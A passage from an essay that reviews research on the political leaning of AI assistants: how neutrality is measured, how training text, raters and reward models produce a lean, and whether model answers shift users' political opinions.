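But a model could present both sides every time and still always conclude that the left was right, so the essay includes a stricter score, which also counts answers that present both sides but favor one. By that score, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. The Post had exaggerated how often GPT-5.5 left out the conservative side, but it was right that the model's answers leaned left.

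Other AI models did the stricter scoring, and they may misjudge where the centre is. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. If the judges in the repeated test did the same, GPT-5.5's true figure is below 72.6%. The writer compared two judges with each other and checked samples by hand, but the judges could agree and still share a slant, as could the developers' own graders.

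### Approval from both sides

People who disagree about a policy may still agree about what makes a good answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) build on this possibility by defining neutrality in terms of how much each side approves of an answer. They reject the midpoint of a political test and the spread of opinion in surveys as neutral points, because nobody has argued that either is neutral.

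The definition has two steps. Let s₁ be the average approval that an answer gets from one side of an issue, and s₂ the average approval from the other. First discard every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other answer does better with one side and no worse with the other. The answers left over form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Then, from the frontier, choose the answer with the smallest gap:

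neutral answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

Suppose supporters and opponents of a rent cap score four answers about it, using invented numbers. Both sides give a refusal 0.35 and a vague summary 0.60. A clear account of both cases gets 0.70 from supporters and 0.66 from opponents, and an essay for the cap gets 0.78 and 0.45. The refusal and the summary have no gap, but they are eliminated because both sides score the clear account higher. The clear account then wins because its gap is 0.04 and the essay's is 0.33. Without the frontier, a developer could achieve perfect neutrality with an answer that both sides rated equally low.

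To test this, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans mainly over values, including abortion, gun control and police funding. They took ten questions on each issue from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and put them to five models: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. They also had GPT write three other kinds of answer: one arguing for each side, and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

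The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and, for each issue, read and rated one answer without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval), so a score of 0.60 means that the average rating was a little above the middle, not that 60% of people approved.

| Answer | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side | Share of issues on the frontier |
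|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

The default responses of four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT's had the widest gap. Grok's average gap was only 0.01, as small as the balanced answer's, but both sides approved of its answers only weakly, and another answer beat Grok's on 19 of the 20 issues. Grok's average was also small because large gaps in opposite directions offset each other. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy.

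The balanced answer met the definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues, and no other answer did so on more than 15%. On average, both sides gave it less than 10% lower approval than an answer that argued their own case, and they rated it almost as fair. Stray and colleagues therefore found that people slightly preferred answers they agreed with, whereas Hall had told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party. The preference is small enough that a balanced assistant might keep most of its partisan users.

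Abortion was the hardest case, with conservatives approving of the balanced answer 26% less than of an answer from their own side. Liberals' approval fell by 14% on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people's objections to hearing the other side at all, not to any imbalance in the text. Someone who regards abortion as killing, for example, would see giving each side a paragraph as a concession. One participant who opposed school vouchers wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin".

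This suggests a problem with the definition, which rewards a group for being hard to please. Suppose that opponents of rent caps come to distrust AI and mark every answer down by 0.10. An answer that pleased both sides equally now has a gap, and to close it the assistant must say something the opponents like more, although nothing about rent caps has changed. Stray and colleagues, replying to a broader worry, say that neutrality should give people who disagree a source of information they all trust. By that standard, an assistant that one side distrusts has failed, whatever the reason for the distrust.

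They also limit their claim to questions of value. On questions of fact, equal approval could require an assistant to be vague about something true because one side dislikes it. They suggest that opposing groups would catch each other's falsehoods, but haven't tested this.

### Equal approval and unequal effects

An answer that both sides like equally may still change one side's views. The tenant who turned against rent caps could well have given the assistant's answer the top rating, because it respected her view and taught her something. A landlord might also have given it the top rating and kept his opinion. There would then be no approval gap, even though the cap had lost a supporter.

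One comment in the study suggests how this happens. A participant who liked Gemini's answer on the minimum wage said, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well." The remark doesn't prove that the participant's position changed, and the survey couldn't have detected a change because it asked for positions only before people read the answers. But participants commonly said they liked an answer because it introduced them to a new perspective. If that happens more often to supporters of a higher minimum wage than to opponents, opinion will move against a higher minimum wage.

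An unpopular answer may also have no effect on users' views. A paragraph in favour of legal abortion that angers a conservative will probably not persuade them. A developer therefore can't infer from the approval gap which way users' opinions shift, and GPT's gap of 0.12 is not evidence that it makes anyone more liberal.

Greater approval might increase an assistant's influence. Participants who approved of an answer also tended to trust the model that wrote it and to want to use it again. People usually give more weight to sources they trust, so an assistant that both sides trust could shift more opinions than one that half the country ignores. That would be good if its answers were accurate and complete, but it would make any remaining one-sided effect larger.

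### Standards written by experts

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, used professional judgement instead of public opinion to assess answers about the news. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence analysts helped to write the rules for its *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Under these rules, what counts as neutral depends on the request. A model should argue one side when told to, correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and give a balanced answer to a question about values. An essay arguing for rent caps can therefore pass if the user asked for one, but the same essay would fail as an answer to an open question.

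Specialists applied the rules to sample answers and agreed fairly well. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.72 out of 1 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way it leaned. Wilde and colleagues then adjusted AI judges until their verdicts mostly matched the specialists', and used them to grade the replies that four models current in May 2026 gave to 3,135 prompts with web search available.

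Gemini 3.1 Pro gave neutral answers to 83.0% of the prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 to 82.2%, GPT-5.5 to 74.8% and Grok 4.3 to 70.1%. The judges then sorted the answers that were not neutral by political direction. Among those with a clear lean, left-leaning answers outnumbered right-leaning ones by 15.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, 12.7 to 1 for Claude and 4.9 to 1 for Gemini. For Grok, right-leaning answers outnumbered left-leaning ones by 4.2 to 1.

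These ratios make the lean look larger than it is because they leave out the answers that passed. Even if every one of Claude's failures had a clear direction, about 16.5% of its answers would lean left and 1.3% right. The same calculation gives about 14.1% and 2.9% for Gemini. Claude's ratio is more than twice Gemini's, but its maximum share of left-leaning answers is only about 2.4 percentage points higher. Up to 23.7% of GPT-5.5's answers could lean left, and up to 24.2% of Grok's could lean right.

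A neutral answer can also be wrong. Claude did well on neutrality, but 41.1% of its responses contained at least one claim that the judges marked false, compared with 8.9% of GPT-5.5's. Claude made more claims per answer, but that explains only part of the difference. These figures are rougher than the neutrality results because the specialists agreed much less about facts, with an agreement score of 0.39, and the AI judge tended to reject claims that specialists accepted. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's finding that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or sources. Because that figure combines the three kinds of failure, it doesn't show how many answers were biased.

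The main weakness of expert standards is that outsiders have to trust the experts. Forum AI chose panels with varied political and professional views, but it keeps its full decision rules private. Some of the rules it has published are open to dispute. Its rule on sources, for example, treats Al Jazeera as state-controlled and the BBC as editorially independent. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. Their measure of direction also covers only the American left and right, so it would miss a tilt towards particular parties like the one the Dutch authority found.

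### Where the direction changes

The methods measure political lean from different neutral points, but they mostly find a lean in the same direction in the default responses of GPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about American politics.

| Model family | Public ratings, 2025 | Washington Post, June 2026 (left only / right only) | Approval, 2026 (liberal minus conservative) | NewsBench, May 2026 (clear leans) |
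|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Strongest left slant | 80% / 3% | 0.12 | 15.5 left to 1 right |
| Claude | Left | 43% / 0% | 0.06 | 12.7 left to 1 right |
| Gemini | Near neutral | 7% / 0% | 0.07 | 4.9 left to 1 right |
| Grok | Second-strongest left slant | 40% / 33% | 0.01 | 4.2 right to 1 left |

The columns cover different model versions, and they aren't fully independent, since Hall worked on both the 2025 ratings and NewsBench, and the Post reused the 2025 questions. Even so, ordinary readers, a reporter and panels of experts are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. There is good evidence that these defaults have a moderate liberal lean but poor evidence about its size, as the fall in GPT-5.5's left-only answers from 80% to 15.8% shows.

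Grok has no consistent political direction. The Post and Forum AI tested the same version, Grok 4.3, and got opposite results. The Post's result rests on about 30 questions, of which Grok answered 12 from the left only and 10 from the right only, so replacing two or three questions could have reversed it. When a model leans left on some issues and right on others, its overall direction depends largely on which issues the tester includes.

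Other models' political lean can also reverse depending on the issue. In the approval study, conservatives liked most of the default responses better than liberals did on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. A single left–right score hides these reversals and doesn't describe the answers given to a user who asks only about vouchers.

The American scale may not apply outside the United States. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) covers six models and 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election. When the request was neutral, GPT's responses were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, while Grok's mostly supported the proposal on 50. This doesn't place Grok on the left or the right, because the proposals included some from each side. No model mostly opposed any proposal, which may only mean that models tend to agree with whatever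 a question proposes. Answers can also vary with the language of the question. In Barmettler's Swiss tests, GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across languages 98% of the time, compared with 50% for Mistral's model.

Forcing a choice can make a moderate lean look extreme. IBTimes UK reports that when Convovo demanded a recommendation in each midterm race, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%. A model that slightly preferred one party in every race would produce the same figures as one that strongly preferred it, so these percentages measure how consistently a model prefers a party, not how strongly.

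Princeton CITP's audit of ChatGPT's memory found that the direction in which answers shift can also depend on the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the audit's pre-election results for 160 people in five states with close Senate races. The audit compares each account's answers with and without memory, so it measures what memory adds, not whether ChatGPT leans overall.

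With memory on, ChatGPT's answers to Democrats and Republicans were 0.19 standard deviations further apart, though the shift in answers to Republicans could be due to chance. Neither the political slant of the cited sources nor the tone towards the candidates changed noticeably, but for Democratic users, the share of answers that listed the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%. A tester using a blank account would have recorded a single leaning for ChatGPT, based on answers slightly different from those either group received.

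## How a leaning arises when nobody intends one

Researchers using several independent methods have found a moderate liberal lean in the default responses of GPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about American politics. The models' developers promise balance and may be sincere, because decisions about training text, examples and ratings can have political effects even when people make them for other reasons.

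### What people have written

Journalists, academics and forum regulars write far more of the text a model learns from than most people do, and they are not a cross-section of voters.

An early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the politics of training text affects a model's political leaning. The researchers took two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained them further on six collections of similar size. Three came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets, and three from Reddit forums sorted in much the same way. The researchers filtered out hateful posts, then gave each model the Political Compass test, which scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

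Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. The most striking change came from training RoBERTa on left-wing Reddit posts, which moved its social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most changes were much smaller. News text moved RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 on average, and longer training on more partisan text didn't push it to the extremes.

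The Political Compass is a poor guide to how models answer ordinary questions, but Feng and colleagues also found that a model's leaning can affect practical tasks in which nobody has asked for an opinion. They trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. The versions previously trained on left-wing text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, and the versions previously trained on right-wing text did the opposite.

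In this experiment, the researchers chose text for its politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the text that developers actually train models on. Because the largest companies keep their training text private, the team studied three model families whose text is public: Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3. They left out code and mathematics, sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each collection, and had AI models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

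| Collection | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | Initial training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Initial training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Initial training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Later initial training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
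| Preferred and rejected answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Only about one in twenty documents in the initial training text had a political slant, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The three model families use different collections, so the imbalance probably reflects what English text is easy to collect more than any one developer's choices. An AI judge labeled the documents, and such judges can mistake neutral text for left-leaning text. But when Ceron and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, it missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

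The two sides also write about different things. Left-leaning documents more often covered minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning documents focused more on markets, taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A model may therefore have read many more left-wing than right-wing arguments about housing, even if the imbalance across all subjects is modest.

Ceron and colleagues tested whether the models' answers matched their training text. They gave the models 239 statements from European voting aids and compared the models' positions on eight policy areas with those in the training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, although Pythia's was weaker and could be due to chance.

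They warn that this doesn't prove the text caused the answers. The study covered only eight policy areas, and the positions in the collections used for initial training were so similar (their average correlation with one another was 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match text it wasn't trained on almost as well. Feng and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a cause, because they varied the text themselves. Together, the two studies make it likely that training text contributes to the leaning of current assistants, but they don't show how much.

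### Who supplies the examples and ratings

Post-training uses much less text than pre-training, and OLMo 3's post-training text was much more lopsided. Its example answers included more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Ceron and colleagues don't explain why. Developers often have existing models write such examples, so older models may be passing their leanings on to newer ones.

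People's ratings could also create an unintended leaning. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 questions from Pew opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with how 60 groups of Americans had answered. A score of 1 meant a model's spread of answers was identical to a group's.

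The answers of OpenAI's davinci, which had no post-training, resembled those of liberals (0.774) and conservatives (0.773) about equally. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, resembled both groups less, and the drop was larger for conservatives (to 0.683) than for liberals (to 0.721). One reason for the lower scores is that text-davinci-003 usually put nearly all its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, while even Democrats were divided.

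Training on ratings can turn a small preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model's answers. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer about rent caps that begins by discussing sitting tenants, perhaps because most raters rent. If training rewards whichever answer most raters prefer, the model may learn to begin that way almost every time. This can happen even if no rater thought about housing policy and the developer asked only which answer was clearer.

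OpenAI's tuned models most resembled people who were liberal, well educated, well off and not religious. This roughly matches the raters OpenAI had reported for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) explains that the opinions of raters, and even of companies, can pass into models. But Santurkar and colleagues don't conclude that this happened with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its untuned ones, so human feedback doesn't always change whose opinions a model resembles.

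Researchers disagree about when the leaning appears. Rozado (2024) found no left-wing leaning in five base models (models before post-training) in *The political preferences of LLMs*, but their answers were so incoherent that he called the result inconclusive. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as its tuned versions, though less consistently. The model's correlation with its training text rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. For OLMo 3 at least, the initial text seems to have set the direction of the leaning, and post-training made it stronger and easier to see.

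Rozado also moved models to chosen places on the political spectrum by post-training them on modest amounts of partisan text. A developer that finds a leaning in its model can therefore probably reduce it with more post-training, wherever the leaning came from.

### Can rewarding truth produce a leaning?

A developer might hope to keep raters' politics out of a model by rewarding only accuracy. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this with reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the main model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements. Three sets came from Wikipedia, science questions and questions that invite common mistakes. AI models wrote the fourth, which contained obvious facts and falsehoods.

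The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, the left-leaning statements got higher average scores. The gap was usually wider for larger models.

Political content in the training sets can't easily explain this. Fulay and colleagues found that about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others was political, and they removed that content before training.

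They also tested whether style caused the leaning. If false statements contained the word "not" more often, and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model might give both lower scores. A simple program that used only short sequences of words would then show the same leaning. It did for the facts written by AI, but not for the other three sets, so style probably explains only part of the result.

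A third explanation is that the facts favour the left, because people on the right dispute more of them. This is plausible for climate change, but it doesn't fit the other topics well. Science doesn't settle whether unions are good for a country or whether the death penalty is justified. In the researchers' regression, the reward models' preference for the left-leaning statement was about three and a half times as strong on labour unions as on climate change. On taxation and the death penalty, they scored the right-leaning statement higher.

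The leaning may instead come from the models' earlier training data. Pythia was trained on The Pile, which has about two and a half times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. A model that learns to reward true statements may end up rewarding statements that sound like its more reliable sources, which may use one side's vocabulary. Fulay and colleagues didn't test this explanation and leave the cause open. They also warn that the AI model that wrote the political statements might have made one side's sound more factual.

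A developer can use accuracy to defend only some of an assistant's political leanings. If the assistant leans left on climate change because it reports the temperature record correctly, the developer shouldn't change those answers. If it also prefers left-wing statements about unions, the developer needs another justification for that preference.

### Is a left-wing leaning inevitable?

Developers commonly say they want models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that any model that is harmless and honest must lean left. In practice, he says, harmlessness means preventing hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which are progressive concerns. Honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus, which people on the far right more often reject on climate and vaccines. Values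 that many conservatives put first, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, don't appear in developers' guidelines. He concludes that researchers who call the leaning a defect are arguing against making AI safe.

Hagendorff is right that a developer can't write a rule about harm without some view of what counts as harm. But that doesn't make avoiding harm a left-wing aim. Opponents of abortion believe it kills a child. Supporters of tougher policing want to protect victims of crime, and opponents of rent caps worry about newcomers who can't find a home. A model that avoids harm will lean left on these issues only if someone has already decided whose harms matter most. Hagendorff comes close to conceding this when he writes that a conservative might want a model to be less harmless "in the liberal sense".

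He supports the link with research on people and governments, such as findings that liberals are more open to new ideas and that left-wing governments spend less on the military and reduce inequality. Even if these findings are correct, they don't show that a harmless answer must be a left-wing one. In citing some of them, he also assumes what he needs to prove, since lower military spending reduces harm only if it doesn't make an attack more likely.

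Honesty has a similar problem. An honest assistant will contradict someone who denies climate change, but also a supporter of rent caps who denies that the caps ever lead a landlord to sell. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues in support, but their reward models gave higher scores to the right-leaning statements on two topics.

Evidence from current assistants also counts against the claim that a left-wing leaning is inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers to the Washington Post, and this didn't make them harmful or dishonest. Anthropic's published traits include respect for traditional values, so developers can put such values into their guidelines. Hagendorff also makes little use of helpfulness in his argument, though a helpful assistant would write as good a leaflet for a conservative campaigner as for a progressive one. He does show that some common definitions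 of harm will produce a left-wing leaning, which a developer that chooses one of them can foresee.

### Do models share their makers' politics?

A study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* found large political differences between models from different companies, which should lean the same way if the usual safety goals always led to the same politics. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues tested 19 models from the United States, Europe, China and the United Arab Emirates. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures born after 1850, without asking for an opinion. They then had the same model rate, on a five-point scale, how positively each description portrayed the person. They repeated this in the six official languages of the United Nations.

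The researchers also tagged the figures with political ideas, such as human rights or market regulation, to see which ideas each model favoured. Western models were generally more favourable to figures with liberal values such as human rights and inclusivity. Chinese models were more favourable to supporters of state stability and economic control, and more negative about Chinese dissidents. Models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured supporters of free markets. Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive and environmentalist figures, while xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism.

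Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of these differences may come from how the models rate text. A model that learned to treat criticism of dissidents as normal might rate a hostile description as neutral, which would hide part of its leaning. De Bie told Dolan that the models match what are "commonly perceived" to be their creators' views, which is weaker evidence than asking the engineers what they believe or reading their instructions.

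The results probably have both intended and unintended causes. The same model often leaned differently in Chinese and in English. Differences in what people write in each language explain this more easily than a company setting separate political goals for each. But Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so the government certainly had an aim, even if the engineers did not.

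Grok and Gemini probably learned from much of the same English text, so their differences suggest that the companies' choices matter. Musk has promoted xAI's models as an alternative to left-leaning AI, so Grok's leaning is probably intended. Google has announced no comparable wish to favour progressives, and Gemini's leaning could be an unintended result of filtering or rating. Buyl and colleagues tested finished models, so they couldn't separate these causes. That would require testing the same company's model before and after each stage of training, and reading the guidelines used at each one.

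### When a known leaning stays in place

A developer that has never tested its assistant can honestly say that it didn't intend a leaning. Large developers can no longer claim ignorance, because researchers have published so many findings about their models. Philosophers disagree about whether a developer that knows about a leaning and leaves it alone intends it.

In a tradition that goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, people intend only their goals and the means they choose to reach them. A dentist who drills a tooth knows that it will hurt but doesn't intend the pain, and she would be glad if it didn't hurt. Similarly, if an assistant's leaning disappeared and the developer wouldn't try to restore it, the developer never intended it. Under the same tradition, however, causing a harmful side effect still requires a good enough reason.

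The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that a person intends every consequence she foresees as certain or probable. A developer that knowingly releases a left-leaning assistant would then intend its leaning. But this view would also erase the distinction between neutral aims and neutral effects wherever effects are foreseeable. Rawls's state knows that some children will leave their sect after learning about their rights, so on Sidgwick's view it would intend them to leave.

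Under a position between these two, the developer's reason for leaving the leaning in place determines whether it is a side effect or an aim. If every correction the developer tried made the answers less accurate, or if it had no time to fix the problem, the leaning is still a side effect. But it becomes an aim if managers decide to keep it because they like its politics, even though nothing in the model has changed. This seems the best account, but outsiders will find it hard to apply because they rarely learn a company's real reasons.

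People's politics may also affect whether they think a leaning is deliberate. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing it will affect the environment, and who says he doesn't care about that effect. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. If people judge assistants in the same way, conservatives will tend to see a left-wing leaning as deliberate and liberals will tend to see it as accidental, even if they agree about what the developer knew.

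Developers can reply that correcting a leaning also requires a political decision. To even out the political documents in the Dolma 3 sample, a developer would have to delete about 44% of the left-leaning ones or find thousands more right-leaning ones. A rule against intentional bias would forbid deleting one side's writing to change a model's politics. The developer would also have to explain why it chose equal numbers rather than the balance of opinion among voters or experts. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend equal numbers, partly because some views, such as defenses of Nazism, don't deserve an equal share.

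This reply is strongest when the leaning is in how much space the assistant gives each position, because correcting it requires a view of how much space each should get. It is weaker when the assistant does worse work for one side. If a developer finds that its assistant writes careful essays in favour of rent caps and careless ones against them, it can improve the careless essays without deciding where the political centre is.

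## Whether answers change users' opinions

An assistant's political leaning matters mostly because it might change users' opinions, which researchers can test by experiment. An experiment's relevance to neutral design depends on what the researchers told the model to do. Some told it to persuade people, and others gave it a political slant without telling users. These experiments are useful warnings, but no developer that promises neutrality claims to build such a product. Ordinary use is more like the experiments in which researchers didn't tell the model to persuade, or told it to be balanced or informative.

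### Models told to persuade

When researchers tell a model to change people's minds, it usually succeeds to some extent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured each participant's attitude to an assigned political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant then talked to a model, or read a single message written by one, and answered the same questions again. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the research included nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 dialogues.

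Conversations shifted people's opinions more than single messages did. Models were most persuasive when they included many facts and claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

In a December 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates in real elections. About 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters on the opposing side shifted by around 10 points.

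Persuasion can also change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies that used real UK petitions, including one to let asylum seekers work. The researchers compared people who had talked to a model with a control group on six outcomes, including donating money.

A developer that gave its assistant such instructions would not be aiming for neutrality, whatever the effect on users. The experiments therefore show what a campaign or a dishonest company could do, but they don't show how a neutral assistant affects someone who asks it about rent caps.

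### A slant the user doesn't know about

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with a tool that suggested how to continue a sentence. About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some unaided and some with the tool, which the researchers had set to favour one answer. People who used the tool argued for that answer more often, and they also moved towards it in a survey afterwards.

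Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later extended the method to political subjects such as the death penalty, in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Participants' opinions again moved towards the slant, even when they were warned about it before or after writing.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations instead of suggested text. About 300 Democrats and Republicans talked freely with a liberal, a conservative or an unslanted model while they formed opinions on unfamiliar topics and divided a city's budget between services. Those who talked with a slanted model tended to move towards its side, even when that side was opposed to their own party's.

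Users may also be unaware of an accidental leaning, so these results are closer to the problem of neutral design. But the researchers made their models far more partisan than GPT, Claude or Gemini are by default. Fisher and colleagues also chose topics on which few people had a view to defend, which probably made participants easier to persuade. The experiments give good reason to think that a strong slant changes users' opinions even when they don't know about it, but can't show whether a mild one does.

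### No instruction to persuade

In the best-known study of ordinary models, *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered voters during the 2024 US presidential campaign, when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic candidate. Of these, 695 had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. Participants divided 100 points between Biden and Trump to show which way they leaned.

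Among those who talked to a model, Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. After adjusting for people's starting positions, the increase relative to the writing group ranged from 1.5 points with Llama to 2.3 points with GPT-4. Biden's average share rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among undecided voters, and stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters.

Only one side moved here, whereas the balanced answer about the invented town made strong supporters less supportive and strong opponents less opposed, so this pattern doesn't look like the effect of a balanced answer. Potter and colleagues also had an AI model rate the conversations, and it rated all three models as favouring Biden, whichever candidate the user preferred.

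But the size of the leaning doesn't predict the size of the shift very well. Llama favoured Biden the most and GPT-4 favoured him the least, yet GPT-4 had the largest effect overall. The effects followed the order of the leanings only among undecided voters, who moved furthest after talking to Llama. Some Trump supporters reacted against answers they saw as left-wing and ended up supporting Trump more firmly, which may be why a milder leaning sometimes moved people more.

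The study's headline figure, a rise in Biden's lead from 0.7% to 4.6%, makes the change look bigger than it was. Potter and colleagues counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who went from 50 to 51 added a full vote. They also measured the shift immediately, used a single prompt, and compared the conversations only with writing. Earlier research on campaigns suggests that such shifts fade, and that voters are harder to move as election day approaches.

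A newer and larger experiment detected no effect from ordinary conversation. The 2026 revision of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, participants were randomly assigned to answer with or without first talking to a model for three minutes. In some conversations, the model had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In others, it was told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. For these natural conversations, the researchers chose models whose survey answers were especially liberal or conservative on the topic, and checked whether users moved towards the model's side.

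The estimated shift in users' opinions towards the model's side was −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hidden instructions to argue a side added 10.6 points. Comparing liberal models with conservative ones could miss a shift that both caused in the same direction, but users' opinions after talking to either kind were much the same as after a balanced conversation or no conversation.

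This is strong evidence against large effects and weaker evidence against small ones. Aldahoul and colleagues report the uncertainty as odds ratios, which convert to a range of about −1.7 to +1.4 points at the same rate as their other results, so they could easily have missed a real shift of one point. Participants could only support or oppose a proposal, so someone who went from strong to weak support would also have counted as unchanged. Potter's 100-point scale could detect such a change.

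The null result may also have a simpler cause, which is that the model was fairly even-handed in natural conversations. Half of those conversations ended on the side the researchers had assigned to the model, as expected by chance. A model that picks liberal answers when told to act as a voter in a survey may still discuss the same topic fairly evenly with a user. If so, the experiment showed that fairly even conversations don't move people much, but it didn't test the effect of default responses that visibly lean to one side.

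In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared texts with different framing. Their 1,912 American participants read about two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read GPT-4o summaries, written either with only an instruction to act as a historian and teacher or with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. The researchers kept all the AI summaries factually accurate. They then asked participants for opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

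The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, 3.67 after its deliberately liberal ones and 3.36 after its deliberately conservative ones. The difference of a tenth of a point between Wikipedia and the ordinary summaries is small, but it is about half the difference between Wikipedia and the liberal summaries. Readers could not notice it because each saw only one version.

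Two protests are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, though supplementary tests suggested that GPT-4o described many similar events in a liberal way. GPT-4o's text left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline. Someone who thinks it leans left or right on strikes would interpret the gap differently.

### Balanced and informative answers

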